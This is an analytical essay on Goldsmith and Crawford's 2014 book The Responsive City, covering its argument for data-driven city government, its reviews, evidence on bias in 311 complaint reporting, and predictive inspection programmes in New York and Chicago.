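# The Responsive City (2014) by Stephen Goldsmith and Susan Crawford

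## The book, its argument and its reception

*The Responsive City: Engaging Communities Through Data-Smart Governance* is a 2014 book by Stephen Goldsmith and Susan Crawford about how American city governments could use data to serve their residents better. Jossey-Bass, an imprint of Wiley, published the 208-page book in September of that year. In a Harvard Gazette interview, Goldsmith called it more a practitioner's book than an academic one. He hoped officials who were short of money and worn down by complaints would learn from it that affordable tools exist. Goldsmith and Crawford call a city responsive if it learns from its dealings with residents and acts on what it learns, ideally before anyone complains.

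Goldsmith and Crawford come from opposite political sides. Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, became known there for managed competition, in which city departments bid against private firms for work. He was chief domestic policy adviser to George W. Bush's 2000 presidential campaign and New York's deputy mayor for operations in 2010 and 2011. Crawford, a law professor who writes about telecommunications, worked on Barack Obama's transition team in 2008 and then on science and technology policy in his White House. They share the view, as Goldsmith put it in Harvard Magazine's *Analytics has the power to transform government*, that people can argue about how much government should do and still agree that "it ought to do well" whatever it takes on.

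Both also have ties to Michael Bloomberg. Goldsmith was his deputy mayor, and Crawford sat on his advisory council on technology, according to the biographies in Goldsmith and Crawford's *About the Book* (2014). Bloomberg wrote the foreword. His foundation and the MacArthur Foundation funded Data-Smart City Solutions, the Harvard Kennedy School project from which the book grew, and a programme officer at the MacArthur Foundation contributed to the text. New York under Bloomberg is one of the three main cases, along with Boston under Thomas Menino and Chicago under Rahm Emanuel. These ties don't make the accounts false, but Goldsmith and Crawford are describing programmes that their patron and former colleagues ran, and Goldsmith worked with the New York analysts he praises, so outside evidence is needed on how well those programmes did.

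A few terms recur throughout. 311 is the phone number, and now also the apps and websites, that residents of many US cities use to report non-emergency problems such as potholes or dead streetlights. A customer relationship management (CRM) system, in which Boston replaces "customer" with "constituent", is software that records each request, sends it to a department and tracks it until someone closes it. Predictive analytics uses past records to estimate where a problem is most likely, so that inspectors or crews can go there first. Open data are government records that a city publishes in a form anyone can download and analyse. Discretion is a public employee's freedom to choose how to act in a particular case. It matters most for frontline workers, the inspectors, social workers and road crews who deal directly with residents or places.

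### The argument

In the Progressive era, roughly the 1890s to the 1920s, reformers fought party machines such as New York's Tammany Hall, which ran city politics by trading jobs and contracts for votes. They introduced rules about who could be hired, for what duties, and how a city could buy things. These rules made favours harder to hand out, but they also left honest employees little room for judgment. In the Introduction, Goldsmith and Crawford describe what remains as "centralized, compartmentalized bureaucracies that jealously guard information" and adhere to strict work rules. They blame these bureaucracies for residents' frustration and record-low trust in government.

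Goldsmith (2014) had set out much the same history three months earlier in *Digital Transformation*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that the "freelance mentality" of the era of machine politics is returning to city hall under better conditions. Employees can again look for problems and act on them, but data now connects them to the rest of government, and the public can inspect the results. The Progressives prevented abuse by limiting what employees could do, whereas Goldsmith would prevent it by making their actions visible, an idea that he and Crawford call accountable discretion.

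"Cities are organized vertically, and people live horizontally," Goldsmith told the Gazette. A family with an abandoned house next door may need building inspectors, the police and the refuse service, each of which keeps its own records and reports to its own chief. Departments also tend to judge themselves by activity, so a road crew can do well by its department's count while leaving potholes unrepaired. In Goldsmith's example, the crew drives over four potholes on the way to the first one on its morning list, because its instructions don't cover those four.

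Goldsmith and Crawford argue that data can help by giving power to three groups. Employees get tools that help them perform better and deal more personally with the people they serve. Residents can see and understand the city's problems, and so take part in solving them. Leaders get predictions from records that several departments have pooled. Goldsmith and Crawford expect these gains to reinforce each other in a "virtuous cycle", and in the closing chapter, *Toward Responsive Cities*, they put employees' "discretion and common sense" first among the opportunities.

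Crawford described the underlying system as a "stack" of layers, each dependent on the one below. The city first needs fibre-optic connections, so that staff can share large files, and sensors at places such as bridges, tunnels and main roads. It then publishes the data it collects, inside and outside government. Data scientists search the data for trouble spots, and officials act on the findings and perhaps change policy. According to Goldsmith, publishing the data lets employees see what other agencies know and helps residents hold city hall to account, and outsiders may spot solutions that officials missed.

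The eight chapters follow this order only loosely. The first covers CRM systems and apps. The second and third are about residents, with examples from Chicago, Rio de Janeiro, New York, Austin and Chennai, and the fourth treats the city as a digital platform. Chapter five is about employees, and chapter six is about analysing records from several departments, with mortgage fraud and fire prevention as cases. Much of chapter seven is about civil service and procurement rules. Chapter eight discusses the future, using Indiana's analytics and New York's 311 service as examples, and the policy needed when governments use private data.

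### What stands in the way

Elizabeth Fu's *Working Toward Responsiveness*, a review for government finance officers, picks out the barriers that the book names. The first is the "narrow and technical definition" of good work by public employees. New York, for example, has more than 2,000 job classifications, including "temporary full-time permanent intermittent police officer". The next is silos, departments that cannot or will not share information. In 2011, after nine years and $2 billion of investment in its emergency line, New York still could not track its response when several calls came in about one incident. The city held all the necessary information on some 30,000 calls a day but had not combined it.

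Crawford called procurement, the process by which a city buys goods and services, "an enormous barrier." City rules require a detailed specification in advance, whereas private firms often build software in rounds and change the plan as they learn. If a city discovers halfway through that it ordered the wrong thing, its contract may make the mistake very hard to correct. Crawford also wanted technologists to work in city hall for two or four years and then return to industry, but found that civil service rules made this difficult.

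Some resistance comes from experience. Goldsmith said that the average agency official associates gathering information from the public with an evening meeting where people scream for three and a half hours, and has little desire for more of the same. Privacy objections are harder to dismiss. Residents wary of "Big Brother" and lawyers worried about their clients' privacy nearly stopped New York's HHS-Connect, which let authorised workers in hospitals and social services link a client's records with those of schools and courts. Goldsmith and Crawford treat divisions between departments mainly as obstacles, but this dispute shows that some of those divisions also protect people's privacy.

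Goldsmith and Crawford look to strong mayors to overcome these obstacles. A mayor can order departments to share data, appoint a chief innovation officer and protect staff whose experiments fail. Goldsmith wanted a leader "who will question effectiveness". The book's tone about such people is openly admiring, and its seventh chapter, *Rethinking Government*, compares reformers inside city hall with Odysseus, Dorothy and Frodo. Harvard Magazine noted the paradox that loosening a hierarchy requires authority from the top. Relying on mayors also makes the programme fragile, because a reform that depends on one mayor's backing may not interest the next. Bloomberg and Menino had both left office by the time the book appeared.

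### Reviews of the book

Academic journals seem to have ignored the book, which was discussed in magazines and at public events. The advance praise was warm, though not all of it was disinterested. The Ash Center's press release, *Harvard Professors Release Guide to Help Civic Leaders Leverage Data* (2014), quotes Emanuel, the mayor of Chicago, one of the book's three main cities, commending Goldsmith and Crawford and calling his city "the leader" in the field. It also quotes Newt Gingrich, the Republican former Speaker of the House, and Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America. The range of people quoted supports the claim that the book appeals across parties.

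The most searching review, by the urban analyst Aaron Renn, appeared in City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, which had published Goldsmith's report that June. Renn liked the book's optimism and found Goldsmith and Crawford candid about job rules and contracting, but thought they could sound "techno-utopian at times". His main objection was about priorities. Chicago's use of data to predict where rats will gather may work very well, he argued, but rats are far down the list of the city's problems. Cities already have plenty of data on their debts, their pension liabilities and the extraordinary cost of building public transport, but lack the political will to act on it.

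This counts against the book's larger promise, that pooled data will help leaders with the "grand challenges" facing cities, but not against its smaller one. Renn accepts that a city cannot wait until its pensions are sound to fix what it can. He also suggests that success in one area makes failure in others harder to tolerate. After Compstat, New York's data-based system of police management, no mayor could be casual about crime, and perhaps voters will come to demand the same seriousness about debt. One example from policing is thin support for that hope, because voters notice crime, while an underfunded pension can stay out of sight for decades.

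Fu's friendlier review explains Goldsmith and Crawford's idea of "retail government" through their comparison with a shoe shop, Finish Line, where past purchases shape what a customer sees on a tablet. In the municipal equivalent, a Boston worker saw a request for recycling stickers on a phone app, happened to be nearby with some, and delivered them 18 minutes after the resident asked. This charming story shows what a little freedom allows, but not how often such things happen or what they cost. The shop is also an imperfect model, because a retailer can concentrate on the customers who buy, while a city owes service to people who never ask for anything.

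Worth's *The Responsive City* reports that Jennifer Bradley of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told an audience the book was among the best she had read on cities, then asked Crawford some of the hardest questions. Crawford had described how Buffalo maps residents' complaints to choose neighbourhoods for extra help. This reminded Bradley of redlining, in which maps of "problem areas" were used to deny neighbourhoods money. Crawford answered that residents now have access to the data too, and can organise online and "virtually march on City Hall". Bradley also wondered who has the time, given that people still have to make dinner. Crawford replied that online engagement takes "just shards of attention", whereas a public meeting takes an evening. Both answers assume that the residents with most to lose are online and inclined to use the tools. Crawford did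 say that government must make sure cheap internet access reaches everyone, thereby conceding that in 2014 it did not.

### The wider quarrel over smart cities

Renn, Fu and Bradley were responding to this book, but a larger body of criticism concerns the "smart city", a loose label for any city that relies heavily on sensors, networks and software. Crawford did not much like the label and preferred "responsive" because she cared more about contact between a city and its residents than about cleverness. Ben Green's *The Smart Enough City* (MIT Press, 2019) is a leading example of this criticism. Green had designed technology for New Haven, Memphis and Boston. His closing chapter criticizes companies such as Sidewalk Labs, Hitachi and Y Combinator and does not mention Goldsmith or Crawford.

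Green calls this error "tech goggles", the habit of seeing a social or political problem as a technical one with a single best solution. People with this habit reshape the world to suit the technology, and early success reinforces the habit. Green takes an example from the political scientist James C. Scott, in which German foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted trees in straight rows to measure and maximise timber. Yields soared, but collapsed after about a century because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil rich. Green sees the same mistake in the work of twentieth-century planners such as Le Corbusier, and in an MIT simulation of self-driving cars crossing a Boston junction. As he told Harvard Magazine, making a system more efficient means removing whatever someone has deemed inefficient, and the simulation had left out pedestrians.

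The forest is a good warning for anyone who wants to build a city from nothing, but it applies less well to a programme that changes the order in which an inspector visits buildings, which is closer to what Goldsmith and Crawford have in mind. Green also wants cities to lower institutional barriers and train departments to use data, which is close to Goldsmith and Crawford's advice. He disagrees with them mainly about residents. He writes that apps for 311 "do little to empower residents or generate deeper community ties", while Goldsmith and Crawford expect residents' involvement in services to thicken "the bonds of democracy". Someone who reports a broken streetlight helps the city and may get a quick repair, but gains no say over how the city spends its money. Green's counterexample is Vallejo, California, where participatory budgeting gave residents decision-making power over public funds.

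Some of his best evidence comes from officials in Boston, one of the book's model cities. In 2016 Nigel Jacob and his team in city government published a playbook that advised technology vendors, "Don't worship efficiency", because efficiency assumes the city has already worked out which services to deliver. A year later the city's chief information officer, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, complained of "smartwashing" problems that need real investment. Franklin-Hodge had been listed with Crawford for a Harvard discussion of responsive cities in October 2014.

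In *No, We Don't Need Dumb Cities*, Goldsmith and Gardner (2021) reply to two critics of smart cities, the anthropologist Shannon Mattern and Shoshanna Saxe, an engineer at the University of Toronto. Betsy Gardner edits Data-Smart City Solutions. They do not mention Green by name. Mattern worried that smart systems tie a city to commercial suppliers. "Of course," they respond, since cities have always hired contractors for roads and cleaning. They grant that a supplier can trap a city in its own software, and propose better contracts, in which the city owns its data, can leave, and can require newer technology. They add that refusing to modernise only leaves the present suppliers in place with obsolete products. This is a fair point, and the strongest in the piece. Their claim that opponents of outsourcing these tools in effect "oppose helping public employees work smarter" is weaker, because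 someone can want better tools for a road crew and still object to who owns them.

They argue that Sidewalk Labs' largely abandoned district in Toronto was an unusual property deal and a poor guide to other projects. They say the privacy questions it raised call for careful policy, but that such concerns should be "speed bumps, not roadblocks".

Saxe gets a less satisfactory answer. Eleven days earlier, in *As the Chorus of Dumb City Advocates Increases*, Goldsmith (2021) had accused Saxe of setting up "a false choice between people and technology". But Saxe accepts that new technology will always have a place, and asks only that cities redirect some of their energy to durable, well-built basics. ASCE's *What we really need are good dumb cities* reproduces Saxe's point that if data identifies a road that needs paving, someone still has to turn up with asphalt and a steamroller. Renn had said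 something similar about pensions. Goldsmith and Gardner reply that digital tools can make services fairer as well as cheaper. They cite Washington, D.C., where a team in the city administrator's office used data, new technology and residents' advice to redesign the forms people fill in to get help. Green could hardly object to this example, because clearer forms would be useful even on paper.

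## How a city hears of problems: 311 calls, phone apps and sensors

Of the book's three main cities, Boston did most to improve how it handled residents' requests. It opened a call centre with a customer relationship management (CRM) system in October 2008 and launched a phone app, Citizens Connect, the following year. In 2014, a resident who found an overflowing bin could photograph it in the app and add a title and description, while the phone's GPS supplied an approximate address. The CRM system logged the request and sent it to the Public Works Department, where staff saw it in an app called City Worker. After emptying the bin, the crew could close the case from the street, and the resident would get a message that the work was done.

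Boston built City Worker because city employees turned out to be the heaviest users of its app for residents. According to the City of Boston's *City Worker App* page, the first version, in spring 2011, gave the parks department's arborists a map and a list of their cases, and they did more tree inspections than before. A version for Public Works that autumn let staff create, close and reassign cases in the field. The city credits the app with faster responses but doesn't say how much faster.

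The 18-minute delivery of recycling stickers depended on this live list. A worker with a list printed that morning would not have known that someone around the corner wanted stickers.

In the summer of 2013, as Mayor Menino prepared to retire, Crawford and Dana Walters studied how the system had developed. For their paper, *Citizen-Centered Governance*, they interviewed 21 city employees and several outside partners and gathered data on the system's use. According to the urban affairs magazine Next City, about 60% of people phoned, a quarter used the website and about 20% used the app, which had drawn a lot of press attention. These figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than 100%.

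Crawford and Walters found that the CRM system had produced the first data on departments' performance that the departments themselves trusted. It also led Parks and Public Works to cooperate more closely. But the streetlight division and the redevelopment authority each used separate software, and nobody could follow a case from one system to another. Crawford and Walters also acknowledged that Boston, unlike New York and Chicago, had not concentrated on prediction or on open data for its own sake. In 2013 the city responded well to residents but did little to address problems before they complained.

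Most of the people interviewed for the study ran the system or worked with it, and Goldsmith's Data-Smart City Solutions was among the study's supporters. The interviews are good evidence that departments had come to trust their own numbers, but weaker evidence that streets improved. Nigel Jacob, who co-chaired New Urban Mechanics, the innovation team in the mayor's office, acknowledged this to Next City, saying, "We're still in the claim-making phase."

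### Checking up on city hall

Citizens Connect also put residents' photos on a public map, which lends some support to Goldsmith and Crawford's hope that residents will hold city hall to account. A resident who can see that a neighbour's request has been open for two months, while the city fixes similar faults elsewhere in days, can complain about a specific delay. Open data allows the same comparison across a whole city, and budget charts allow residents to compare spending too. Harvard Magazine cites Goldsmith and Crawford's example of Palo Alto, California, which put interactive charts of its budget priorities online.

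In *Surfacing the Submerged State*, Buell, Porter and Norton (2017) tested a narrower idea in Boston, that people think better of government and engage with it more when they can see its work. They showed 125 people from the Boston area one of three versions of a website about service requests. The first gave only totals, the second added a map of requests that residents had opened or the city had closed the day before, and the third also mapped the backlog of unresolved requests. Trust in government was 0.33 points higher, on a standardised scale, among people who saw the map of recent requests than among those who saw only totals. It was 0.26 points lower among people who also saw the backlog than among those who saw only recent requests on the map, but this difference was only marginally significant in so small a sample.

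This is a problem for the accountability claim, because residents need to see the backlog to judge the city, but the city gains more trust by leaving it off the map. A rise in trust also doesn't show that anyone is checking on the city, since a resident who finds it neglecting her street should trust it less.

The larger study followed 21,786 users of Citizens Connect from October 2013 to October 2015. In September 2014 the city released a version of the app that let crews send back a photo of the finished work. Only some crews posted photos, so users received their first one at different times, and Buell and colleagues could compare each person's behaviour before and after. Users submitted 59.8% more requests, in 37.7% more categories, after receiving their first photo. That was about 0.4 extra requests a month, and the effect was no longer significant by the twelfth month.

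The estimates imply that photos encouraged reporting only among people who had seen the city resolve at least about 60% of their requests. Below that level, people reported less after getting a photo, though only 3% of those who received photos were in this group. Users could get a photo only after making a request and having a crew complete it, so the photos were not assigned at random. Comparing each person's reporting over time accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for changes in a person's circumstances, such as a move to a street in worse repair. Everyone in the study already used the app, so the extra requests came from people the city was hearing from anyway.

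### Sensors

Crawford's "stack" includes bridge and road sensors because they can find faults that nobody has complained about. Phones can detect some faults too. In 2011 and 2012, New Urban Mechanics and several partners developed Street Bump, an app that ran while a resident drove. The phone's accelerometer, which senses movement, registered each jolt, and GPS recorded where it happened. The city mapped the results and could add the faults to its repair schedule.

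The City of Boston's *Street Bump* page reports that the app found sunken manhole covers four times as often as potholes, though drivers had mostly complained about potholes. The city worked with utility companies to fix 1,250 of the worst covers. People who felt these bumps had either blamed something else or not thought them worth reporting, so the complaints had given the city a wrong idea of what made its roads rough.

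Street Bump still relied on volunteers. Chris Osgood, the other co-chair of New Urban Mechanics, said in the Volpe Center's *Mapping Speed Bumps from Your Mobile* (2014) that "the idea of donating data to government is still very foreign." Volunteers also needed a smartphone and a car, so the app collected data only on streets where people with both drove. A fixed sensor on a bridge doesn't depend on who owns a smartphone or a car, but someone in government has to decide which bridge to monitor.

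### Who complains

In August 2015 Boston combined its hotline and Citizens Connect in a single 311 service with a redesigned app. Requests from Jamaica Plain, a neighbourhood younger and better educated than the city as a whole, then rose by 234.5%, compared with 82.3% citywide, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*. They rose because complaining had become easier, especially for the kind of people who lived there, not because the neighbourhood had deteriorated. The number of complaints alone therefore can't show how much is broken, because it also depends on how readily people report problems.

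Suppose two blocks have ten potholes each. Residents of the first report six, and residents of the second report two. The city repairs every reported pothole within three days, so its figures show perfect and equal service, yet four potholes remain on the first block and eight on the second. If the city then divides next year's repair budget according to complaints, the first block will get three times as much money as the second for the same damage, even though no official has favoured anyone.

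Researchers can detect this if they have an independent record of what is broken. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, used one from Kansas City, Missouri, where inspectors had scored the surface of 29,884 street segments from 0 to 100. They divided the city into squares 500 metres across and calculated how many street complaints each should have produced between 2014 and 2017, given its street condition, length of road and number of properties. Other things being equal, streets scoring 40 should produce twice as many complaints as streets scoring 70, because they are twice as far from a perfect 100. They then divided the actual number of complaints by the expected number. Residents complained less than expected in 407 squares and more than expected in 583.

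The under-reporting areas had a median household income of $35,626 and were 55% Black, while the over-reporting areas had a median of $76,768 and were 80% white. Streets were also about 20 points worse in the under-reporting areas. Part of that gap comes from how under-reporting is calculated, because bad streets raise the expected number of complaints and so make an area more likely to fall short of it. Better evidence comes from a separate survey, in which residents of under-reporting areas rated street maintenance 2.15 out of 5, compared with 2.91 in over-reporting areas, so they had noticed the state of their roads. When they did call 311, it was mostly about property conditions and other safety matters. Kontokosta and Hong infer that people with more serious problems nearby don't report potholes.

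Service differed less than the difference in reporting might suggest. In 2017 Kansas City repaired an average of 2.9 potholes in each over-reporting area and 2.4 in each under-reporting one, and the median repair took four days in both. But the under-reporting areas had worse roads. Kontokosta and Hong also calculated how the city would distribute some 1,665 repairs under different rules. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods would get 413 if the city went by complaints alone, and 626 if it first corrected the complaints for reporting habits.

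Few cities have such scores for everything that can go wrong. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports instead. The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the branch is there, and any further reports before an inspector arrives show how often people report it. Suppose the city receives 50 further reports about 100 branches over a combined 500 days of waiting. The reporting rate is 50 divided by 500, or 0.1 a day, so a new branch will lie there for ten days on average before anyone reports it.

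They applied the method to more than 100,000 reports about New York's street trees and more than 900,000 reports to two Chicago departments. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, the first report of a hazardous tree of average size took 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. When tree roots were damaging a pavement or sewer, the first report took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Richer, whiter and more densely populated areas of New York reported faster, but some of these patterns differed in Chicago.

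Slow reporting caused only part of the delay. The city dealt with the most dangerous trees within two days of the problem arising in Manhattan, compared with 14 days in Queens, and some of that difference came after the first report. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but the city was slow to act. Bhandaram worked for New York's parks department, which was considering remedies such as ranking cases by when the damage probably occurred and sending inspectors to areas that seldom report.

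The method assumes that people keep reporting a problem at the same rate after the first report. A public map could make this assumption false, since someone who sees that a neighbour has already reported a branch may not report it too. Liu and colleagues did check their estimates against storm damage, whose date is roughly known.

More recent work from New York shows how misleading raw complaints can be. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million reports from 2021 to 2023 with about a million inspections, excluding those prompted by complaints. They trained a model that uses information about each neighbourhood to help estimate conditions in adjacent ones. When they trained it on reports alone, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.10 with inspectors' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect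 one. Adding inspections to the training data raised the correlation to 0.53. Under the same conditions, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents made more reports.

The inspections covered only five of the 139 types of problem in the data. For the rest, Balachandar and colleagues had to assume that people's reporting habits resemble the average for those five. That may not be true of noise, for example. Reports were still useful for some problems, notably rats, where they helped fill the gaps when inspections were scarce.

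Software that sorts complaints can carry the bias further. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) proposes such a system for New York, with a fairness measure that compares the number of complaints the city escalates from each area with the number residents file there. The paper concedes that gaps in reporting carry over into this measure unless someone corrects the numbers first. If residents report few of their area's problems, the area could get its fair share of attention by this measure and still have most of its problems ignored.

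### Goldsmith's correction

In *The Responsive City Cycle*, Goldsmith and Gardner (2022) accept that 311 reports, like comments at public meetings, tend to favour people who know how to work the system. They tell a story from Amen Ra Mashariki, a former chief data officer of New York, who looked at a map of 311 complaints about rats and was surprised to find none from the housing where he grew up. He asked the maintenance manager, who said there were still rats, but "we just quit reporting them as nothing seemed to happen."

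Kim Desmond, San Diego's chief race and equity officer, gave a similar warning about her city's app. She said cities usually judge themselves by how fast they resolve requests, which leaves out everyone who never made one. She maps the reports to find gaps, then talks to people in those neighbourhoods.

In response, Goldsmith and Gardner distinguish between active and passive sensing. A resident who calls 311 or attends a meeting is an active sensor, while an air monitor or a program that reads public social media posts is passive and requires no action from residents. They want cities to use more passive sensing to learn the views of people who don't volunteer them. This would help with problems nobody has noticed, but the tenants in Mashariki's story had already told the city about the rats and needed an exterminator. Goldsmith and Gardner do say that a city will lose trust if it gathers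 information and fails to act on it, which fits the drop in reporting that Buell and colleagues found among users whose requests went unresolved.

Oakland's $100 million paving plan of 2019 relied much less on who complained. The city divided the money for local streets using a formula that included the miles of road in poor condition and the share of underserved residents. Some people from wealthier, whiter neighbourhoods booed the official who explained it.

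Cities can also use cameras to find problems without waiting for complaints. In the Data-Smart City Solutions article on Jamaica Plain, the economist Khahlil Louisy compared residents' reports with 4,856 pavement defects that a survey vehicle had found by camera and laser. Only 79 of a sample of 1,000 reports lay within 50 metres of a defect. Louisy concludes that a city needs both sources, because residents report what bothers them and the vehicle records hairline cracks that only an engineer would care about. The conclusion is sensible, but the low overlap is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the reports covered 14 years and the vehicle recorded the streets only as they were when it passed. Crews had presumably filled many of the old potholes by then.

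### Boston starts again

In the mid-2020s Boston was still running 311 on its 2008-era platform. An earlier attempt to replace it used Salesforce software, and the City of Boston's project page lists that attempt as unfinished. Hoodline's *Boston’s 311 Hotline Gets Quiet ‘Heart Transplant’ In Tech Shakeup* (2026) reports that one effort lasted nearly four years and cost far more than planned without producing a working system. The city then chose Creatio, a CRM system, and Cartegraph, which tracks physical assets such as traffic signs. Together they should let staff follow a request from the first call to the crew that makes the repair, which Crawford and Walters found staff could not do in 2013.

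This time the city switched in stages. It began with requests for information, which made up more than half of all calls, and had those working in under three months. Street lighting, one of the divisions with separate software in 2013, was the first basic services team to switch, according to the City of Boston's *Public Works Street Lighting Performance Dashboard*. In February 2026, chief information officer Santiago Garces estimated that 40% to 60% of the planned functions were live, and the city expected to finish by mid-year.

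Staff can change the new system without writing code. In Government Technology's *Boston 311 Services Shaped by Adaptable, AI-Powered Platform*, Jay Greenspan, who directs technology for basic city services, said one member of his team had built an application for the Election Department within weeks. Creatio also uses AI to recommend the next step in a case and to let staff ask questions in ordinary language, and Boston plans to explore AI for routing requests. Greenspan expected to be able to measure "in the near future" whether any of this had improved services. If the city measures only the time from report to repair, it will miss the wait before anyone reports a problem, which in Queens could last for months.

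## Combining city records to predict problems: New York and Chicago

Boston's CRM system queued residents' requests, but staff couldn't tell from the queue which complaints involved a real danger. New York and Chicago tried to work this out from records they already held. The book's sixth chapter, *The Data-Smart City*, is about such attempts.

Analysts first have to match each department's records to the right building, since one department may record a building by its address and another by the nearest junction. They then look at buildings where inspectors found the problem in the past, and work out which features were more common there than elsewhere. They weight each feature by how closely it goes with the problem, and combine the weights to score each new case. Inspectors visit the highest-scoring cases first. Their findings go back into the records, and the analysts use them to adjust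 the weights.

### New York's illegal apartments

Mike Flowers, a former counsel to a Senate investigations subcommittee, joined the Bloomberg administration at the end of 2009 and worked alone for six months before he could hire an analyst. The team's first few projects produced no useful results. In the spring of 2011, fires in two apartment buildings in the Bronx and Brooklyn killed five people. Landlords had illegally converted both buildings. Illegal conversions divide up the space to fit in more tenants, often without proper fire exits. Some landlords in the city were putting beds next to basement boilers.

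New York received more than 20,000 complaints a year about suspected illegal conversions and had about 200 building inspectors, according to Harvard Magazine. Most people who complained had never been inside the building and were guessing from the rubbish or the number of parked cars. Flowers writes in *Beyond Open Data*, his chapter in Beyond Transparency, that only 8% of the complaints concerned high-risk conversions. Many complaints came from lower Manhattan, which "blows up like a tomato" on a map of them, Flowers said in Computerwoche's *How Big Data Save Lives in New York City*, but inspectors were far more likely to find illegal conversions in Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx.

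To match the records, Flowers's team used the city's identification numbers for buildings and plots of land. One analyst wrote a program that turned addresses and junctions into those numbers. Two of the most useful predictors were unpaid property tax, which the finance department knew about, and foreclosure filings by banks, which appeared in court records. Unpaid tax can help predict fires because the two tend to occur together, even though one doesn't cause the other. Perhaps owners short of money are more tempted to pack in tenants, but the model doesn't depend on that explanation.

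The team didn't need expensive equipment. It began with a couple of old desktop computers and a version of Excel that broke down after 36,000 rows. Flowers ruled out new training for inspectors because he thought it was too hard to reorganise a large workforce around a new process, and he avoided new forms because they got in the way of fieldwork. Inspectors saw the priority level in the system that already assigned their visits, and they could still reorder the list if they knew better.

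In *Efficiency through Strategic Data Analysis* (2012), a post for the White House, Flowers reported that the rate for vacating illegal conversions had risen from 13% to 70% with no increase in the operating budget. His later account gives 8% instead of 13%, possibly because the two figures measure different things. According to The Living Library's *City Data*, 13% was the share of inspections that ended in an order to vacate, whereas the 8% is the share of complaints that turned out to be high-risk.

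Flowers's predictors also included neighbourhood demographics, so two identical buildings with equally reliable owners could get different scores because of who lived nearby. Including demographics may improve the prediction, but the score is then harder to justify to a landlord or tenant than one based on the building's own record.

### Finding danger sooner

Flowers acknowledged that inspectors eventually visited the site of every complaint, so reordering the complaints could not change how many of the reported conversions they found. If the rate of vacate orders had risen to 70% across all 20,000 complaints, inspectors would have issued 14,000 orders a year instead of 2,600. The 70% must therefore describe the complaints near the top of the list.

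Suppose a city has 1,000 complaints, 80 of them about dangerous buildings, and its inspectors can make 100 visits a day. If they go in no particular order, they find about eight dangerous buildings a day for ten days and reach them on day 5.5 on average. If a model instead puts 70 of the 80 into the first day's visits, and the other ten are spread evenly over the remaining nine days, the first day's hit rate rises from 8% to 70% and the rate on later days falls to about 1%. The inspectors still find all 80 dangerous buildings, but they reach them on day 1.6 on average.

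This removes 310 days of danger across the 80 buildings, which is a real gain. Flowers's team counted its results in a similar way, as a reduction in "fire-risk days". Deaths from fires and collapses were too rare to show whether the programme was working. Flowers explains the measure in his chapter but gives no total.

Ranking complaints can help a city find more of the dangerous buildings if it has too few inspectors to reach every complaint, or if landlords have time to hide an illegal conversion before a late visit. It couldn't help New York find conversions that nobody had reported, because the model scored complaints as they came in. In neighbourhoods where people seldom call 311, a dangerous building might never get a score.

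Some of the rise to 70% may also have come from the priority label itself, because an inspector who expects danger may look harder or be readier to order people out. The team could have checked this by hiding the scores and sending inspectors to a random mix of high- and low-scoring buildings, but Flowers, who ran the programme and is the source of its results, describes no such test.

### Fires, mortgage fraud and 911

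The book also describes New York's model of fire risk. According to City Journal, the city combined data from several sources to identify high-risk buildings, which inspectors then targeted for upgrades. A model that scores buildings, and not just complaints, can direct an inspector to one nobody has reported. But its success is harder to measure, because a building that doesn't burn after an upgrade might not have burned without one.

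Flowers's team used similar methods to streamline investigations of mortgage fraud. Harvard Magazine mentions this work but does not give the number of cases or the money recovered, so the example adds little evidence that prediction works.

The work on 911 mainly involved matching emergency call records that the city had failed to combine. Until the city connected them, it couldn't tell why some residents waited longer for help than others. Flowers's team worked out what data each department held and how it fitted with the rest. Harvard Magazine credits the team with fixing the system, but measuring delays is only a first step towards shortening them.

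### Chicago's shared data and its rats

Chicago's analysts could draw on a large stock of public data. The city had put its crime data online several years before the book appeared, and it was using a grant from Bloomberg Philanthropies to build a data platform with a standard mapping interface. Crawford explained that smaller cities without Chicago's resources could use the platform to understand their own records. She also admired the Array of Things, a set of sensors around the city's central Loop district that would send measurements of noise, humidity and light directly to an open platform.

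Crawford called Chicago "very advanced" in using predictive analytics to target inspections. The book's examples include predictions about rats, which let the city act without waiting for residents to complain. Renn thought these predictions were a minor matter compared with the city's other problems. Goldsmith listed rodents with traffic and crime when he summarized what Chicago could predict.

Neither his summary nor City Journal's review gives a figure for how often the predictions were right. Their accuracy would depend heavily on the data. A model trained mainly on complaints would miss buildings like the one where Amen Ra Mashariki grew up, whose tenants had given up reporting rats. Adding exterminators' findings to the training data would give it a better chance of identifying those buildings.

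### Testing prediction on restaurants

A later Chicago project is a better test of the method. Its trial ran in September and October 2014, and the book came out that September, so it can't include the results. The city published the model's code and data, which let outsiders check its work.

Chicago had about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food establishments, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* page. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* describes how the analysts interviewed inspectors, then combined inspection reports with 311 records, weather and other data. They wanted to predict critical violations, which pose an immediate health hazard (for example, food kept at the wrong temperature). They trained the model on 17,075 routine inspections from between September 2011 and April 2014. Its inputs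 included past violations, the time since the last visit, alcohol and tobacco licences, and nearby burglaries.

During the trial, inspectors made 1,637 routine visits in their usual order. The analysts then rearranged those visits on paper, with the highest scores first, and calculated when inspectors would have found each violation. Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015) reports that inspectors found critical violations at 258 places, 141 of them (55%) in the first month. In the model's order, the total would have been the same, as in the New York example, but inspectors would have found 178 (69%) in the first month.

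On average the model would have brought inspectors to these 258 places 7.4 days earlier, but the difference varied widely from place to place, with a standard deviation of 25 days. Inspectors would have reached some places with critical violations later than they did.

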